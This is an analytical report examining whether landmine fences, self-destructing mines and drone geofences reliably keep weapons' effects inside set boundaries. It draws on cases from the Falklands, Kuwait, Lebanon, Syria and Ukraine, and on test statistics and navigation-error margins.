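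The 23 people who entered may all have escaped by luck. If each had a 3% chance of setting off a mine, the chance that all of them would escape was 0.97²³, or about 50%. Even if the risk had been 12% each, they would all have escaped about one time in 20. People also entered in groups, so there were fewer than 23 independent tests. The log is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous it was to be inside, though it is good evidence that the fences kept nearly everyone out.

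For an autonomous weapon, the second question matters more, because a weapon searching the cove for human shapes would very likely have found three people on an open beach before Eynon did. To achieve the same result, people would have to enter the zone around such a weapon less often than they entered the minefields in the Falklands.

The fences also closed off a lot of land that did not need fencing. The fence at Stanley Common, near the capital, enclosed about 3.5 square kilometres that the authorities knew held no mines, including a once-popular picnic spot. It reopened only after a search in 2012. Clearance teams found no mines in roughly a quarter of the 122 areas. Soldiers may have already removed the mines from some of those areas, or the sea may have carried them off, but others had probably never held any.

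Other countries have drawn their boundaries too wide as well. In 2024, members of the Mine Ban Treaty released 1,115 square kilometres of suspect land. They released 80% of it through non-technical survey, in which investigators concluded from records and other evidence that the ground held no mines. A wide boundary is the cautious choice when information is poor, but it deprives more people of land and gives some of them a reason to cross it.

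### The marker disappears

Signs and fences have to last as long as the mines behind them, and often they don't. Paint fades, posts rot and bushes grow over the wire. People also take fencing because they can use it, so the International Mine Action Standards, the guidelines that clearance organisations follow, recommend making warning signs from material with little other value. The Falklands legislature made it an offence to remove a fence or sign, but such a law needs police to enforce it, and many mined countries have few to spare.

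Animals got through the Falklands fences more often than people did. Four cattle entered area 56 on 25 February 2008, and eleven days later four cattle had to be removed from the same area again. Either nobody had repaired the fence properly, or the animals had found another way in. This happened even though the fences were maintained, the islands were at peace, and a bomb-disposal unit was nearby.

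Sand can also bury fences as well as mines. At Yorke Bay, near Stanley, dunes up to ten metres high built up over some of the mined ground in 38 years.

A minefield with some of its markers missing can be worse than one that was never marked. Villagers who have learned that signs mean danger may take a gap between signs for a safe path.

Decay hardly matters over a few hours. In the commander's six-hour square, shellfire, a passing vehicle or an enemy who wanted civilians to wander in would be more likely to bring down the signs.

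### The mine moves

Even an intact fence does not protect civilians from mines that have moved outside it. Handicap International, a charity that works with mine survivors, warns in its German fact sheet *Landminen im Faktencheck* that heavy rain can shift mines from where soldiers laid them, so even people who know which paths to avoid may be in danger.

North Korea has laid mines in small wooden boxes that float, and rain has carried some across the border into South Korea. On 31 July 2010, after heavy rain, two men found such mines near a stream in Yeoncheon, a county on the South Korean side. An explosion killed one man and injured the other, and soldiers then found dozens more mines along the waterways. The border is one of the most heavily guarded in the world, but guards watching for people may not notice a wooden box in floodwater.

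The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in southern Ukraine on 6 June 2023 moved mines on a much larger scale. Russian and Ukrainian forces faced each other across the Dnipro below the dam, and both had laid mines near the river. The flood carried some of the mines downstream. The ICRC, which had been mapping hazards in the area, warned that its staff no longer knew where these mines were. The water also knocked down markers, moved mines out of the areas that people had learned to avoid, and made the maps wrong.

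In the Falklands, tides also moved mines, but more slowly. Some mines washed out to sea, and a few came back on other beaches. In May 2021, six months after the UK declared clearance complete, a mine turned up at Yorke Bay. The Falkland Islands Government's *Unexploded landmine successfully disposed of at Yorke Bay* (2021) says that items that have spent years under water are very unlikely to work. The British declaration, however, describes a study by Fenix Insight, the firm that monitored the clearance, which suggests that some types might still explode, although water makes mines less reliable.

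Two years later, the Falkland Islands Government's *Mines found in Hell's Kitchen* (2023) reported several more mines on a beach that clearance teams had already surveyed and cleared. The notice doesn't explain how the mines got there, so they may have moved or the teams may have missed them.

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 required anchored sea mines to disarm themselves if they broke loose. Most landmines have no equivalent mechanism. A landmine that a flood has carried two kilometres works just as it did before, because its mechanism does not depend on its location.

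### The guard leaves

Syria shows how quickly the danger can grow after the people in control of an area have gone.

After the Assad government fell and its army collapsed at the end of 2024, large numbers of civilians went home. Casualties rose 58%, from 1,015 in 2024 to 1,602 in 2025. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, who co-wrote *Landmine Monitor*, attributed the rise to the returns and called it "a post-war crisis".

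The data don't show how many of the casualties were in places that soldiers had once guarded or marked, and many will have been harmed by explosive remnants rather than mines. Still, the increase could have happened without new mines or newly broken fences, simply because more people were walking over the same ground, which raised the number of entries in the equation above.

This is a problem for anyone who plans a zone on the assumption that it is empty. During fighting, civilians stay away because they are afraid of being shot, so the boundary of a minefield near the front can appear to keep them out. They lose that fear when the fighting stops, which is often the same day that the soldiers who knew where the mines were leave. A weapon that is still active then will encounter far more civilians than its users planned for.

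A zone that lasts only a few hours reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If the commander's troops have to retreat in the second hour, the zone loses its roadblocks while the weapon still has four hours left to run.

### The record is lost

Written records of a minefield's boundary allow people to rebuild its fence. Conditions for record-keeping were unusually good in the Falklands, because the war lasted only weeks and the Argentine army, which laid most of the mines, gave the British every map it could.

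The records were still poor. There were no Argentine minefield records for 40 sites outside Stanley. Soldiers had drawn up many of the other records before laying the mines, so these showed the plan rather than what was in the ground. Some records disappeared soon after the war. The British made the problem worse in 1982 by removing 1,855 mines from the minefields without fully recording where they came from.

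Argentina reported taking about 25,000 mines to the Falkland Islands. British forces destroyed 1,855 mines after the war, plus about 3,000 from stockpiles, and clearance teams destroyed 11,621 between 2009 and 2020. That leaves about 8,500 unaccounted for. The British government says that soldiers may never have laid some of them, and that others may have washed out to sea, been set off by wild animals, or been destroyed without a record. It does not know how many mines each explanation accounts for, and it does not rule out that someone will find another minefield.

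Where there were no maps, the British relied on what residents told them and on where animals had died. They then fenced generously, which helps explain the empty areas. This worked because the islands had land to spare. The Monitor reports that some of the military accidents happened while soldiers were looking for the edges of the minefields.

Records are likely to be worse in most other places. At least 25 members of the Mine Ban Treaty have, or probably have, contamination from improvised mines. The groups that made these mines had little reason to map them and even less reason to hand over any maps.

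An autonomous weapon could keep better records than soldiers laying mines. Its software can store the exact coordinates of its zone and a log of where it has been, whereas a tired soldier may have to sketch a minefield in the dark. But the log helps civilians only if someone shares it with them, and an army may want to keep it secret for the same reasons armies withhold minefield maps.

### Need overrides the warning

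People sometimes walk into a minefield even though the sign is standing, legible and correct about where the mines are. In the other failures, people have no correct warning.

Civilians who enter mined areas usually have good reasons. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 2025) describes residents who know or suspect that ground is mined but have no other land to farm and no safer route to school. The Monitor's researchers found that men and boys run the greatest risk, mainly because of their work and because poverty pushes them to take chances. Herders, farm and forest workers, and people who collect scrap metal or wild produce are among those most exposed. In the preliminary figures for 2025, men made up 84% of adult casualties whose sex was known.

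This is hard to fix with a better sign, because people already have the information it gives. A herder whose goats will starve this month may reasonably decide that a small risk of a mine is the lesser danger. Other pasture, a cleared path or another source of income would change his decision. Fences and guards can make entry harder, but a long fence needs many guards, and the people they turn away still need food.

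The global data do not show how many casualties entered mined areas knowingly. Survivors may not want to admit it, particularly where entry is a crime, and researchers cannot interview those who died. The share of casualties caused by knowing entry is therefore uncertain, although researchers describe it in many countries.

Children are a partial exception, because many of them don't understand the warning signs, which therefore protect them less well than adults. *Landmine Monitor* says that children are more likely than adults to handle explosive items deliberately, often because they mistake them for toys. In the preliminary data for 2025, children's share of casualties ranged from 21% in Cambodia to 90% in South Sudan.

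People in need can also cross a boundary within hours of being warned about it. A family with no water left will not wait until evening, even if they have read in a leaflet that the area is dangerous until six o'clock. They may be more willing to wait if they know when the danger will end, which is an argument for short-lived zones, but they have to hear about the end time and believe it.

### What the Falklands had that other places lacked

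The favourable record in the Falklands rests on several conditions that held at the same time:

- The government that built the fences kept control of the ground for all 38 years, and no fighting returned.
- It had the money and staff to inspect the fences, fetch people out and prosecute those who entered deliberately.
- Only about 3,000 people lived on the islands, and they could manage without the fenced land.
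- Residents grew up with the minefields, and everyone heard the same warnings.
- The former enemy helped with maps within weeks of the war.

One case cannot show which of these mattered most. The British government's own explanation is closest to the third. When it asked the other treaty members for ten more years in 2008, it argued that the mines had a negligible effect on people's lives. If few people wanted to enter, the fences had few people to keep out, and the same posts and wire around the only good farmland in a crowded district might have lasted only a month.

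The Korean border suggests that permanent guards are not enough. South Korea is a rich country with a functioning legal system, and its soldiers have watched their side since 1953, but water still carried mines from the other side to two men. In Syria, the first condition was not met, and civilians returned before anyone could fence or clear most of the ground.

The people who entered the Falklands minefields also fit this pattern. Of the 21 recorded in the log as local or foreign, 15 were foreign, even though islanders lived beside the fences all year. Crews from fishing boats and yachts had not grown up with the warnings, and some of them arrived from a side that had no fence.

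An armed force setting up a zone for an autonomous weapon could meet some of these conditions. It could post soldiers on the roads for a few hours, record the boundary exactly and choose ground where few people live. But it could not easily give residents years to learn where the boundary is. In a war, many of the people near a zone will have fled there from somewhere else and, like the yacht's crew, will not know the area.

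## Do self-destructing and self-deactivating mines stop being dangerous on time?

Amended Protocol II lets armies use a timer in place of a guarded perimeter. Most timed mines destroy themselves on schedule, but more seem to have failed to do so in war than tests predicted. A mine that has stopped working still has to be cleared.

### A timer and a battery

US mines have used the same basic self-destruct design since 1970. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a study of the 1991 Gulf War by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, describes how it works:

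1. At launch, the mine receives a physical signal, such as the spin of the shell carrying it, and an electronic one, which starts the self-destruct clock.
2. After a delay that lets the mine come to rest, it runs a check of its own circuits. About 0.5% of mines fail the check and blow up at once.
3. The rest stay active until a victim sets them off or the clock fires the charge. The usual settings are 4 hours, 48 hours and 15 days.
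4. If the clock fails, the battery runs down within 120 days, and the fuze then has no power to fire.

Mines self-destruct at between 80% and 100% of the set time. A mine set for four hours may therefore explode as early as 3 hours and 12 minutes, and for the next 48 minutes nobody nearby can tell when another will go off. With a 15-day setting, this period lasts three days.

Mary Wareham of the campaign group Human Rights Watch explains in Meduza's *Pulling at the fine fabric of international humanitarian law* (2024) that a mine that self-destructs generally leaves nothing behind, whereas one that self-deactivates remains in place.

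Deminers have to treat a mine with a flat battery as live. According to Landmine Monitor's *Backgrounder on US Landmine Transfers to Ukraine* (2024), they must destroy it where it lies, and they run an extra risk when they cut the vegetation around it. US bomb-disposal teams wait 22 days before dealing with a failed Gator, a mine scattered from aircraft. This is one and a half times the longest timer setting.

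### What a contractor found in Kuwait

US forces used 117,634 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War, and all but 864 were Gators. The US Department of Defense told GAO that 99.99% of its mines self-destruct and that the battery back-up works more than 99.999% of the time. At a 99.99% self-destruct rate, about 12 of the mines used in the war should have failed to self-destruct. Conventional Munitions Systems, a US company that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield, reported finding 1,977 that had failed.

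The Department objected that the company had misidentified some of what it found. For example, the company reported finding 746 artillery-fired anti-vehicle mines, but US records showed that only 432 had been fired. The objection is fair, but the 99.99% figure is too high even if we exclude all the artillery mines. That leaves 1,046 failed Gators out of the 116,770 that aircraft dropped across the whole theatre. Even if none were found outside this sector, the failure rate is 0.9%, or 90 times the official 0.01%.

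Some of the Department's experts suggested that US forces may have used many thousands more mines than they recorded. But at the official failure rate, aircraft would have had to drop more than ten million Gators to produce 1,046 failures, and the US stockpile in 1990 held fewer than 700,000. The Department offered no count of its own. Its project manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and thought the company's records were thorough and accurate.

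The estimate in the Army's 1998 field manual fits the evidence better. According to the manual, 2% to 5% of US scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. At that rate, about 2,350 to 5,900 of those used in the Gulf would have failed.

Part of the gap between the manual and the official rate may come from how unarmed mines were counted. In tests of the Gator, 3% of the anti-vehicle mines and 5% of the antipersonnel mines that survived landing never armed, and an unarmed mine cannot self-destruct. The Department based its figures on nearly 67,000 mines tested at a proving ground over 14 years, after which no live mines remained, but testers may not have counted unarmed mines as live.

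The 1,977 mines had therefore failed, but they would not necessarily have exploded underfoot, because most of their batteries had probably run down before the company reached them. Its staff still treated them all as hazardous, and some thought they had seen Gators explode with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat. If they were right, those mines were still dangerous after their batteries had run down. US records attribute no American casualties to American mines, although in 142 cases they do not reliably identify the device.

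These mines might even have met the 1996 standard. It allows one mine in ten to fail to self-destruct, and its 120-day limit applies only to mines that still function.

A timer also gives little warning to people who don't know when it started. According to one Army report on the war, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and American units later moved through the minefields without knowing it. Civilians had little chance of getting information that soldiers could not get from their own side.

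### The M85 in Norway and Lebanon

The best comparison of how a self-destruct device performs in tests and in war comes from the M85, which is a bomblet rather than a mine. An artillery shell scatters 49 of these small charges, and each should explode when it lands. If the impact fuze fails, a slow-burning element should set off the charge shortly afterwards. If that fails too, the M85 has no battery that would run down and disable it.

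In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared Norwegian test results for the M85 bomblet with what clearance teams found in southern Lebanon, where Israel had used it in 2006. King is a bomb-disposal specialist, Dullum worked for Norway's defence research institute, and Østern worked for the charity Norwegian People's Aid.

| | Norwegian test range, 2006 | Lebanon, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bomblets that failed | 1.11% (104 of 9,408) | At least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% at three sites |
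| Share of failed bomblets that were armed | 9% | About 50% |

The three sites don't provide an average failure rate for the whole of Lebanon, because clearance teams only knew about places where bomblets had failed. At another site, a clearance organisation estimated a failure rate of 1.5% to 3% before anyone had fully searched it. But King and colleagues left out shells that had not opened properly, which can leave far more unexploded bomblets. They make a strong case that failure rates of around 10% occurred in combat, but a weaker case that such rates were typical.

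Some manufacturers and governments called unarmed bomblets "non-hazardous". To check this, Norwegian researchers put 93 unarmed M85s through a cement mixer to imitate rough handling, and 18 exploded. In September 2007, a year after the war, a buried M85 with a self-destruct device exploded under a woman picking vegetables ten metres from her back door in the Lebanese border town of Blida (Murray, 2007, *LEBANON*).

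Even a low failure rate can leave many unexploded munitions if enough are used. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release*, which accompanied a new issue of the study, rejects the claim that any manufacturer can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. It adds that even a 1% failure rate for every cluster weapon used in Lebanon would still have left about 40,000 unexploded bomblets.

### Why tests look better than wars

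The Norwegian range was flat and covered with hard gravel, so the impact fuze nearly always worked. The self-destruct device had a chance to act on only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets, and it worked on 26 of them (74%). With so few cases, the true rate could be below 60% or above 85%. King and colleagues calculate that without the device, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%. The test therefore provided very little evidence about the device that was supposed to make the M85 acceptable. Many more bomblets would depend on it on soft soil or in an olive grove.

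Other conditions differed too. Bomblets failed more often when the gun crew used a larger propellant charge, because the shell spun faster and strained the bomblets' parts. The Israeli bomblets were six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones. Soldiers under fire also make mistakes that a test crew would not, but King and colleagues considered Lebanon a fairly easy setting, with good weather, mostly hard ground and professional gun crews who were not under fire.

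US manuals warn that self-destructing mines become less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces. GAO cites an Army study from 2000 that found failure rates of 7% to more than 10% for the artillery-fired anti-vehicle mine. In a test of another US system, the Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, but only one was left able to explode.

A second mechanism helps less if the same event can disable both. Many of the M85s found in Lebanon had been damaged on leaving the shell or in a collision. This stopped them from arming, so neither the impact fuze nor the self-destruct device could work. Suppose a mine's timer and its battery back-up each fail once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, one mine in 10,000 stays dangerous. But if one mine in 500 lands hard enough to disable both mechanisms, at least one in 500 stays dangerous, which is at least 20 times as many.

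### Timed mines in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have had access to timed mines. In March 2022, deminers near Kharkiv found Russian POM-3 antipersonnel mines, which are scattered by rockets. According to ARES's *Russian POM-3 anti-personnel landmines documented in Ukraine (2022)*, a sensor in the ground picks up vibrations, and the mine fires if they are similar enough to footsteps in a stored catalogue. According to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine*, the mine can kill or injure people within 16 metres and reportedly self-destructs after hours or days.

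The POM-3 stores its target profile as data, which makes it closer to newer autonomous weapons than a tripwire mine is. *New Russian land mine poses special risk in Ukraine* (2022), a news article, says that the sensor can effectively distinguish people from animals. That would spare animals, but soldiers, farmers and deminers all have human footsteps. Deminers could wait for the timer to run out, but they would need to know its setting and trust that it had started. Human Rights Watch published a photograph of POM-3s that had failed to deploy, and it is unclear whether the timer would run in a mine in that condition.

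In November 2024, the United States announced that it would give Ukraine antipersonnel mines with limited lifespans. ADAM, one of three types named by Landmine Monitor, comes in artillery shells that each scatter 36 mines with tripwires, set to self-destruct after 4 or 48 hours. ABC News' *The US is sending antipersonnel land mines to Ukraine* explains that Ukraine wanted the mines partly because drones had made armoured vehicles so vulnerable that Russian troops were advancing on foot.

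Officials described the lifespans loosely. In The Moscow Times' *US Cites Changing Russian Tactics as Reason for Reversing Landmine Policy* (2024), a State Department spokesman says that unexploded mines become inert "within two weeks". PBS's *U.S. will allow Ukraine to use American-supplied antipersonnel land mines* gives a range of four hours to two weeks and attributes it to the battery. But according to GAO, that is roughly the range of the self-destruct timer, and the battery can take up to 120 days to run down. A mine whose timer failed could therefore stay live for more than three months past the officials' two-week limit. The mines were also old, since the United States stopped producing antipersonnel mines in 1997.

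The argument for these mines is that they pose less danger after the fighting ends. Ryan Brobst, an analyst at a Washington think tank, told The Washington Times (2024) that they are far less likely to kill or injure civilians. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said they were safer than the mines Ukraine was making for itself. American officials also asked Ukraine to keep the mines out of populated areas, rather than relying on the timer alone.

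Critics reply that an active timed mine distinguishes civilians from soldiers no better than any other mine. Landmine Monitor adds that artillery and aircraft can scatter thousands of them within minutes and with little precision, so they could be more dangerous than mines laid by hand. In *US Landmine Transfers Contravene Long Standing Policy* (2024), Human Rights Watch called on Washington to reverse its decision to transfer landmines. When states were negotiating the Mine Ban Treaty, the United States tried and failed to have timed mines exempted.

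As a rough calculation, suppose fifty ADAM shells scatter 1,800 mines with 48-hour timers. If every timer works and nobody sets off a mine early, the mines are active for a combined 86,400 hours, slightly less than one ordinary mine that stays active for ten years. If 2% of the timers fail, the lower figure in the Army's manual, and those 36 mines stay live until day 120, they add about 102,000 hours, more than doubling the total.

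Even then, each timed mine is active for about 105 hours on average, compared with 87,600 hours for an ordinary mine over ten years. An army would therefore have to scatter hundreds of times as many timed mines to create as much danger over the long term. Landmine Monitor's argument is much stronger for the first two days, when all the mines are live, few people know where they are, and civilians may be fleeing across the same ground.

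Judgments of timed mines also depend heavily on the alternative. Austin compared them with homemade mines that might last for years, and the critics with no antipersonnel mines at all.

### How many trials would prove it?

Testing can put a limit on how often a mechanism fails, but for rare failures it takes many trials. Suppose that each trial has the same chance *p* of failure and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without any failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials that a perfect run would happen by luck no more than 5% of the time:

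(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*

In other words, after *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. King and colleagues give exact numbers, which rise quickly if anything goes wrong:

| Failure rate to be ruled out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 998 | 1,580 | 2,097 |
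| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

By this measure, if no live mine remained after the 67,000 American proving-ground tests, the true rate of mines staying live under those conditions was probably below one in 22,000, far better than the one in 1,000 that mine law allows. But supporting the claim that the battery works more than 99.999% of the time would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. The tests also can't establish how mines would behave in conditions that the proving ground did not reproduce.

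Back-up mechanisms are especially hard to test because they act only when something else has failed. The Norwegians fired 9,408 bomblets to get 35 trials of the self-destruct device. At that rate, 299 trials would have taken about 80,000 bomblets. Engineers testing a mine could save money by disconnecting the timer and checking whether the battery runs down, but that would test the battery only in undamaged mines.

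### The same test for an autonomous weapon

Suppose the commander with the six-hour square wants to know that the weapon will fail to shut down at most once in 1,000 uses. Engineers would need about 3,000 six-hour trials without a failure, or 18,000 hours of operation. Twenty weapons running continuously could complete the trials in just over five weeks. The weapons would survive, so the trials might cost less than testing 3,000 mines.

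But the result would apply only to conditions like those in the trials. If the commander wanted the same assurance for weapons with a damaged antenna or in extreme cold, engineers would need another 3,000 trials for each condition. How a moving weapon should shut down when it loses contact with its operator is a separate design problem that would need its own trials.

Software makes it harder to treat the trials as independent. Mines differ slightly from one another, so testing 3,000 of them covers many small manufacturing variations. Weapons that run the same program may all respond to the same situation in the same way, so engineers may learn little more from 3,000 repetitions of one situation than from the first. A fault that the trials missed could also keep a whole fleet active at once. Engineers would have to repeat at least some of the trials after any software update that affected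 the shutdown.

A physical back-up that does not depend on the program would help, as a mine's battery does. A small drone already has one because it must come down when its power runs out, but people must then treat its warhead as live. A sentry gun connected to a permanent power supply has no such limit unless its designers add one.

Outsiders would also need to see the test results, but King and colleagues report that most manufacturers and governments are unwilling to publish their data or explain how they ran the tests.

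## Can a moving weapon be kept inside a boundary by software?

Software can keep a flying machine inside a boundary quite reliably, as long as the machine can determine its position. Most of the evidence comes from civil drones, which fly in peacetime and usually have good satellite signals. A weapon used in war may lose those signals for hours.

### How a geofence works

Before the flight, the operator loads the coordinates of the zone's corners, and the software joins them into a polygon. The commander's square needs only four corners, but if one is wrong, the software will enforce the wrong boundary. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes a geofence that NASA engineers built and flew in the late 2010s. The engineers held the coordinates to the same data standards as airliner navigation, including checks that nothing had altered or corrupted them since they were recorded.

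The machine then estimates its position. A satellite receiver can provide the position directly. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, from which the computer calculates how far the machine has moved since its last known position. The computer can also compare camera images of the ground below with a stored map. Most systems combine several of these sources, and the estimate always contains some error.

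Next, the software tests whether the estimated point lies inside the polygon. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) outlines one method, which draws an endless straight line from the point in one direction and counts how many times it crosses the polygon's sides. If the count is odd, the point is inside. A circular fence is simpler to check because the software only compares the point's distance from the centre with the radius, but a circle fits most real places badly.

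*Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs* (2018), which examines NASA's polygon software, reports that rounding errors can produce a wrong answer about whether a point is inside a polygon, even when the point is far from the boundary. Young and colleagues therefore ran two different tests side by side and used mathematical proof tools to check the algorithms.

The last step is to act, which has to happen before the drone reaches the limit of its zone. The NASA system, Safeguard, uses three nested lines. At the innermost line, it signals the autopilot to turn the drone away. If the drone reaches the second, Safeguard treats the autopilot as failed and ends the flight, for example by cutting power to the motors. The outermost line is the actual limit of the zone. The gaps between the lines widen with speed, because a faster drone travels further as it falls.

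A geofence can also account for how accurate the position estimate is. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) gives a worked example of a four-cornered fence that uses the aircraft's position, its speed, and the receiver's estimate of its own accuracy.

### The drone, the target and the blast

A civil geofence mainly has to contain the aircraft, but a geofence for an armed drone must also contain its attacks, which can reach outside the zone while the drone stays inside it.

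A drone hovering 200 metres inside the boundary could fire at a lorry 300 metres outside it. A lorry that is inside when the drone fires may also drive out before the missile arrives. At 15 metres per second, it covers 150 metres in ten seconds. If a warhead is dangerous out to 50 metres and hits a vehicle 30 metres inside the boundary, it endangers people up to 20 metres outside.

The weapon therefore has to check the target's position as well as its own. The target's position is usually less certain, because any error in measuring its direction and distance adds to the error in the drone's own position. At a range of one kilometre, a one-degree error in direction shifts the target's estimated position by about 17 metres.

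*AUSLUN* (2026) reports a field test of a peaceful version of this task. A drone hovering at the coast located a robot boat without satellite navigation, with a mean error of 11.4 metres and 95% of errors no larger than 16.0 metres. That is a good result, but a lorry driven among trees by someone trying to avoid detection would be harder to locate.

### How wide must the margin be?

To allow for these errors, a weapon can attack only targets that appear to be at least a certain distance inside the line. A simple formula for this margin, *b*, is:

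*b* = *kσ* + *r* + *vτ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the navigation error, a measure of its typical size, and *k* is the number of standard deviations the designer wants to cover. The warhead's effect radius is *r*, the weapon's speed is *v*, and its reaction time is *τ*.

Suppose that the weapon in the commander's square has a navigation error of 100 metres, that *k* is 3, and that the warhead has an effect radius of 50 metres. The weapon flies at 30 metres per second and takes two seconds to react. Then:

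*b* = 3 × 100 + 50 + 30 × 2 = 410 metres

The margin applies on all four sides, so the part where the weapon may attack is 2,000 − 820 = 1,180 metres across. That is about 35% of the square's area. The table shows that most of the loss comes from the navigation error.

| Navigation error (*σ*) | Margin (*b*) | Usable share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 140 m | 74% |
| 50 m | 260 m | 55% |
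| 100 m | 410 m | 35% |
| 200 m | 710 m | 8% |
| 300 m | 1,010 m | None |

Civil regulators ask for similar calculations. Traficom, the Finnish transport regulator, expects operators to allow for navigation accuracy, deviations from the planned path, map errors and delays. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows a guide from the German aviation authority, also adds the drone's stopping distance. A drone flying at 30 metres per second that brakes by tilting back 30 degrees needs about 79 metres to stop. Adding this to the 410-metre margin would leave only 26% of the square usable, so 410 metres is, if anything, too small.

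The same margin takes up a smaller share of a larger zone. It would leave 84% of a square ten kilometres on each side. Armed forces therefore have a technical reason to ask for large zones, although a commander has fewer encounters to foresee in a smaller one.

The choice of *k* also depends on an assumption about how navigation errors are distributed. If they follow the bell curve and average zero, an error towards a given edge will exceed three standard deviations about once in 740 times. If they average zero but don't follow the bell curve, the most that can be guaranteed is that this happens no more than once in ten times. Camera-based navigation probably falls somewhere between. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026) tested one such system on about 9,000 images that were new to it. Most of the position errors were small, but a few were very large, and a margin that assumes a bell curve will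 be too thin for those few.

### When satellite navigation fails

Without satellite signals, a machine that relies on inertial sensors tracks its position by adding up its own movements, so small errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount *a*, the position error after time *t* is roughly ½*at*². If *a* is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, the error is 18 metres after one minute and about 300 metres after four. If the designers used the 300-metre error as *σ*, the weapon would have no usable area left in the commander's square after four minutes of a six-hour mission.

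Much of the research in 2026 has tried to slow or correct this drift with cameras. A camera can track how the ground moves beneath the drone, but *Evaluation of Monocular SLAM Systems on High-Altitude Nadir UAV Footage* (2026) explains that errors in this tracking also compound from one estimate to the next. The software can correct itself when it recognises a place it has already passed, but long survey flights seldom return to the same place, and one field can look much like another.

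Matching a drone's view to a map avoids the build-up of position error, because each match gives a new position. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) presents a system that compares the buildings in a drone's view with a map of their outlines. The system needs buildings, preferably ones that still match their mapped outlines, so it would have difficulty over open farmland or a heavily shelled town.

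These methods may greatly reduce the typical error, but the safety of a boundary depends on the worst errors. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) notes that a small mean error does not guarantee that an aircraft's navigation is trustworthy or that the aircraft will reach its destination.

Designers could make the weapon widen its margin as its position estimate becomes less certain, and stop attacking when no usable area remains. This would deal with errors the weapon can detect, but if the estimate is wrong and the weapon detects no fault, the margin stays at 410 metres even though the true error may be many kilometres.

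### Drones that strayed into other countries

Errors of that size do happen. In 2025 and 2026, military drones from the war in Ukraine repeatedly entered countries that were not fighting in it.

In the largest case in 2025, more than 30 unarmed drones, apparently from Russia, entered Poland on the night of 9 September. Nobody has established whether Russia sent them there on purpose, so the incident is weak evidence about navigation.

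The Ukrainian drones that entered the Baltic states in 2026 are better evidence, because Ukraine had little reason to send them there. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) gives the Estonian defence minister's count of 39 entries on 12 days between March and November. Six drones came down in Estonia, one after hitting a power station chimney. Livingstone's *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026) reports that another drone exploded at an oil depot in Latvia on 7 May.

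Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states on 11 November. One of the drone alerts covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people.

Russian drones have strayed or flown into neighbouring countries too. Livingstone reports that one hit a block of flats in Romania in May 2026, wounding two people. Another drone exploded in Moldova on 30 September during a Russian attack on Ukraine, according to Militarnyi's *Drone Explodes in Moldova After Violating Airspace During Russian Attack on Ukraine* (2026).

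The Estonian minister said possible causes included mistakes in setting routes, technical faults and the effects of Russian air defences. He had no confirmed explanation for a drone that reached Estonia on 11 November after flying over Lithuania and Latvia. It must have been more than 100 kilometres off any sensible route to Russia, and no practical safety margin would cover a deviation that large.

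He also pointed out that Ukraine had flown thousands of drones against targets near Estonia in that period. If "thousands" means 4,000, about 1% entered Estonian airspace, most for only a few minutes. The total share that strayed was probably higher, because his count excludes drones that strayed into other countries or came down in the wrong part of Russia.

These were long-range drones, and the reports don't say whether any had a geofence. A geofence that used the same false position as the autopilot would not have helped, because it would have shown the drone on course.

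Shooting down a stray drone is not a dependable back-up either. French jets shot one down over Latvia on 8 June, according to AFP's *French NATO jets shoot down stray drone in Latvia* (2026). But in November, Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) reported two failed attempts over Lithuania.

### What civil aviation has shown

NASA's engineers designed Safeguard so that a single fault would not affect both it and the autopilot. It has its own computer, its own means of ending the flight, and a second source of position data, a network of small radio transmitters on the ground. In one series of tests, the engineers flew a drone back and forth across the edge of a rectangular area, and Safeguard detected every crossing and gave no false alarms.

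In another test, the testers flew a drone towards a forbidden area at eight metres per second. Safeguard turned it back three times. The testers then made the autopilot ignore the warnings, as it might after a fault, and Safeguard forced the drone to land before it reached the boundary.

These results show that the approach works when the position data is accurate. An army would find it harder to copy the second position source, because it can't easily set up ground transmitters around a zone that the enemy holds. Young and colleagues also warned that wind affects how far a drone travels after its power is cut, and most of their flights ended in a controlled landing to spare the aircraft. NASA engineers later ended two drones' flights in midair to measure where they would fall (NASA, 2020).

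Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Containment requirements*, an operator can comply by showing that a drone will leave its permitted volume of airspace less than once in 1,000 flight hours, or less than once in 10,000 where the risk is higher. For six-hour missions, those limits equal about one escape in 167 missions and one in 1,667.

Civil drones may escape much less often than that. The Dutch association of professional drone operators, DCRO (2025), estimates the actual rate at around one escape per 100,000 flight hours. The association has an interest in looser rules, and its data come from its members and a manufacturer. Even if the figure is right, it describes flights that nobody was trying to disrupt.

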